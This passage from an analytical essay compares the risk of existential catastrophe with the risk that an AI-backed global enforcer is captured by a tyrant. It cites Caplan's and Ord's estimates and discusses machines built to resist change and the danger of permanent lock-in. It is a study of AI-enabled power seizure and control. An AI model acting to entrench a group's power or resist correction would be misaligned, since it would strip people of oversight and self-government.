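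They are describing what is feasible, not predicting that anyone will do it, and they assume an institution whose dominance nobody contests. Goldstein and Salib doubt that liberal societies would ever create such an institution, but an enforcer strong enough to stop every government would already be one. The assumption is therefore much easier to accept for a captured enforcer than for a world without a guardian.

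### Making limits permanent instead

The same methods could preserve limits on power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list goals that an institution could pursue, including keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons, and always doing what one particular group would have wanted. They suggest that an institution could be built to resist every change except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Machines built this way could put down a coup and still obey the result of an election.

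This would change the comparison of risks, because the danger of capture would come at the beginning. Suppose there were a 10% chance that someone corrupted the enforcer while people were building it, no chance afterwards, and a remaining 0.1% yearly risk of disaster. The chance of escaping both dangers over 500 years would be about 55%, compared with 22% in the original example. But if someone did corrupt the enforcer, the founders would have given a tyrant all the tools for staying in power.

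A tyrant would also find some of the tools easier to use. He could ban philosophy to keep his machines' goals from changing, but an enforcer protecting a long reflection could not, because the reflection is meant to let people change their minds. The enforcer could partly avoid this problem by keeping its machines out of the debate and having them enforce a fixed list of rules. But the machines would still have to recognize when the reflection was over and accept its outcome, so their instructions would need to distinguish a real conclusion from a rigged one.

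People also might not notice when the arrangement became permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could start by making itself secure for a few decades and add more protection later. Citizens who planned to resist before it was too late might never see a clear moment to do so.

### Estimates of the two dangers

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. Spread evenly over a thousand years, the 25% is about 0.03% a year, roughly a seventh of the capture risk in the example.

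He thought people who sought world government as protection from catastrophes might bring about a greater one. But he accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. In a 2008 Econlib post, he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

In 2020, Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which works out at about 0.18% a year. He considered AI the biggest single risk, with a one-in-ten chance of causing such a catastrophe, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He still put the total at roughly one in six in a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*.

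The test gives opposite answers depending on which of these numbers we use. If the enforcer removed four fifths of Ord's total risk and had the illustrative 0.2% yearly risk of capture, it would be worth having only if capture were less than about three-quarters as bad as a disaster. With the yearly rate implied by Caplan's 25% instead, it would be worth having unless capture were at least about five times as bad as a disaster.

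The two estimates are also hard to compare. Ord's total includes the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia, so part of it belongs on Caplan's side of the comparison. It also allows for humanity making serious efforts to reduce the risks, so it is not an estimate of the risk without any enforcement. Caplan's figure leaves out tyrannies that last less than a thousand years. He also thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the rest. If he was wrong about that, a world without an enforcer is more dangerous than his estimates suggest.

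Both men were giving personal judgments about events that have never happened. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning to readers that his figures were meant to convey only "the right order of magnitude". An error much smaller than an order of magnitude can change the test's result.

More recent forecasts mostly address a different question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in May and June 2026, found that experts and forecasters with strong track records thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. The survey defined such an event by the number of deaths, so it could include a disaster from which humanity recovers but would exclude a bloodless seizure of power, even a permanent one.

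A single estimate of the risk of capture also couldn't apply to every enforcer. An inspectorate that has to ask governments for soldiers and a robot army that answers to one commander are unlikely to be equally easy to capture or equally hard to take back.
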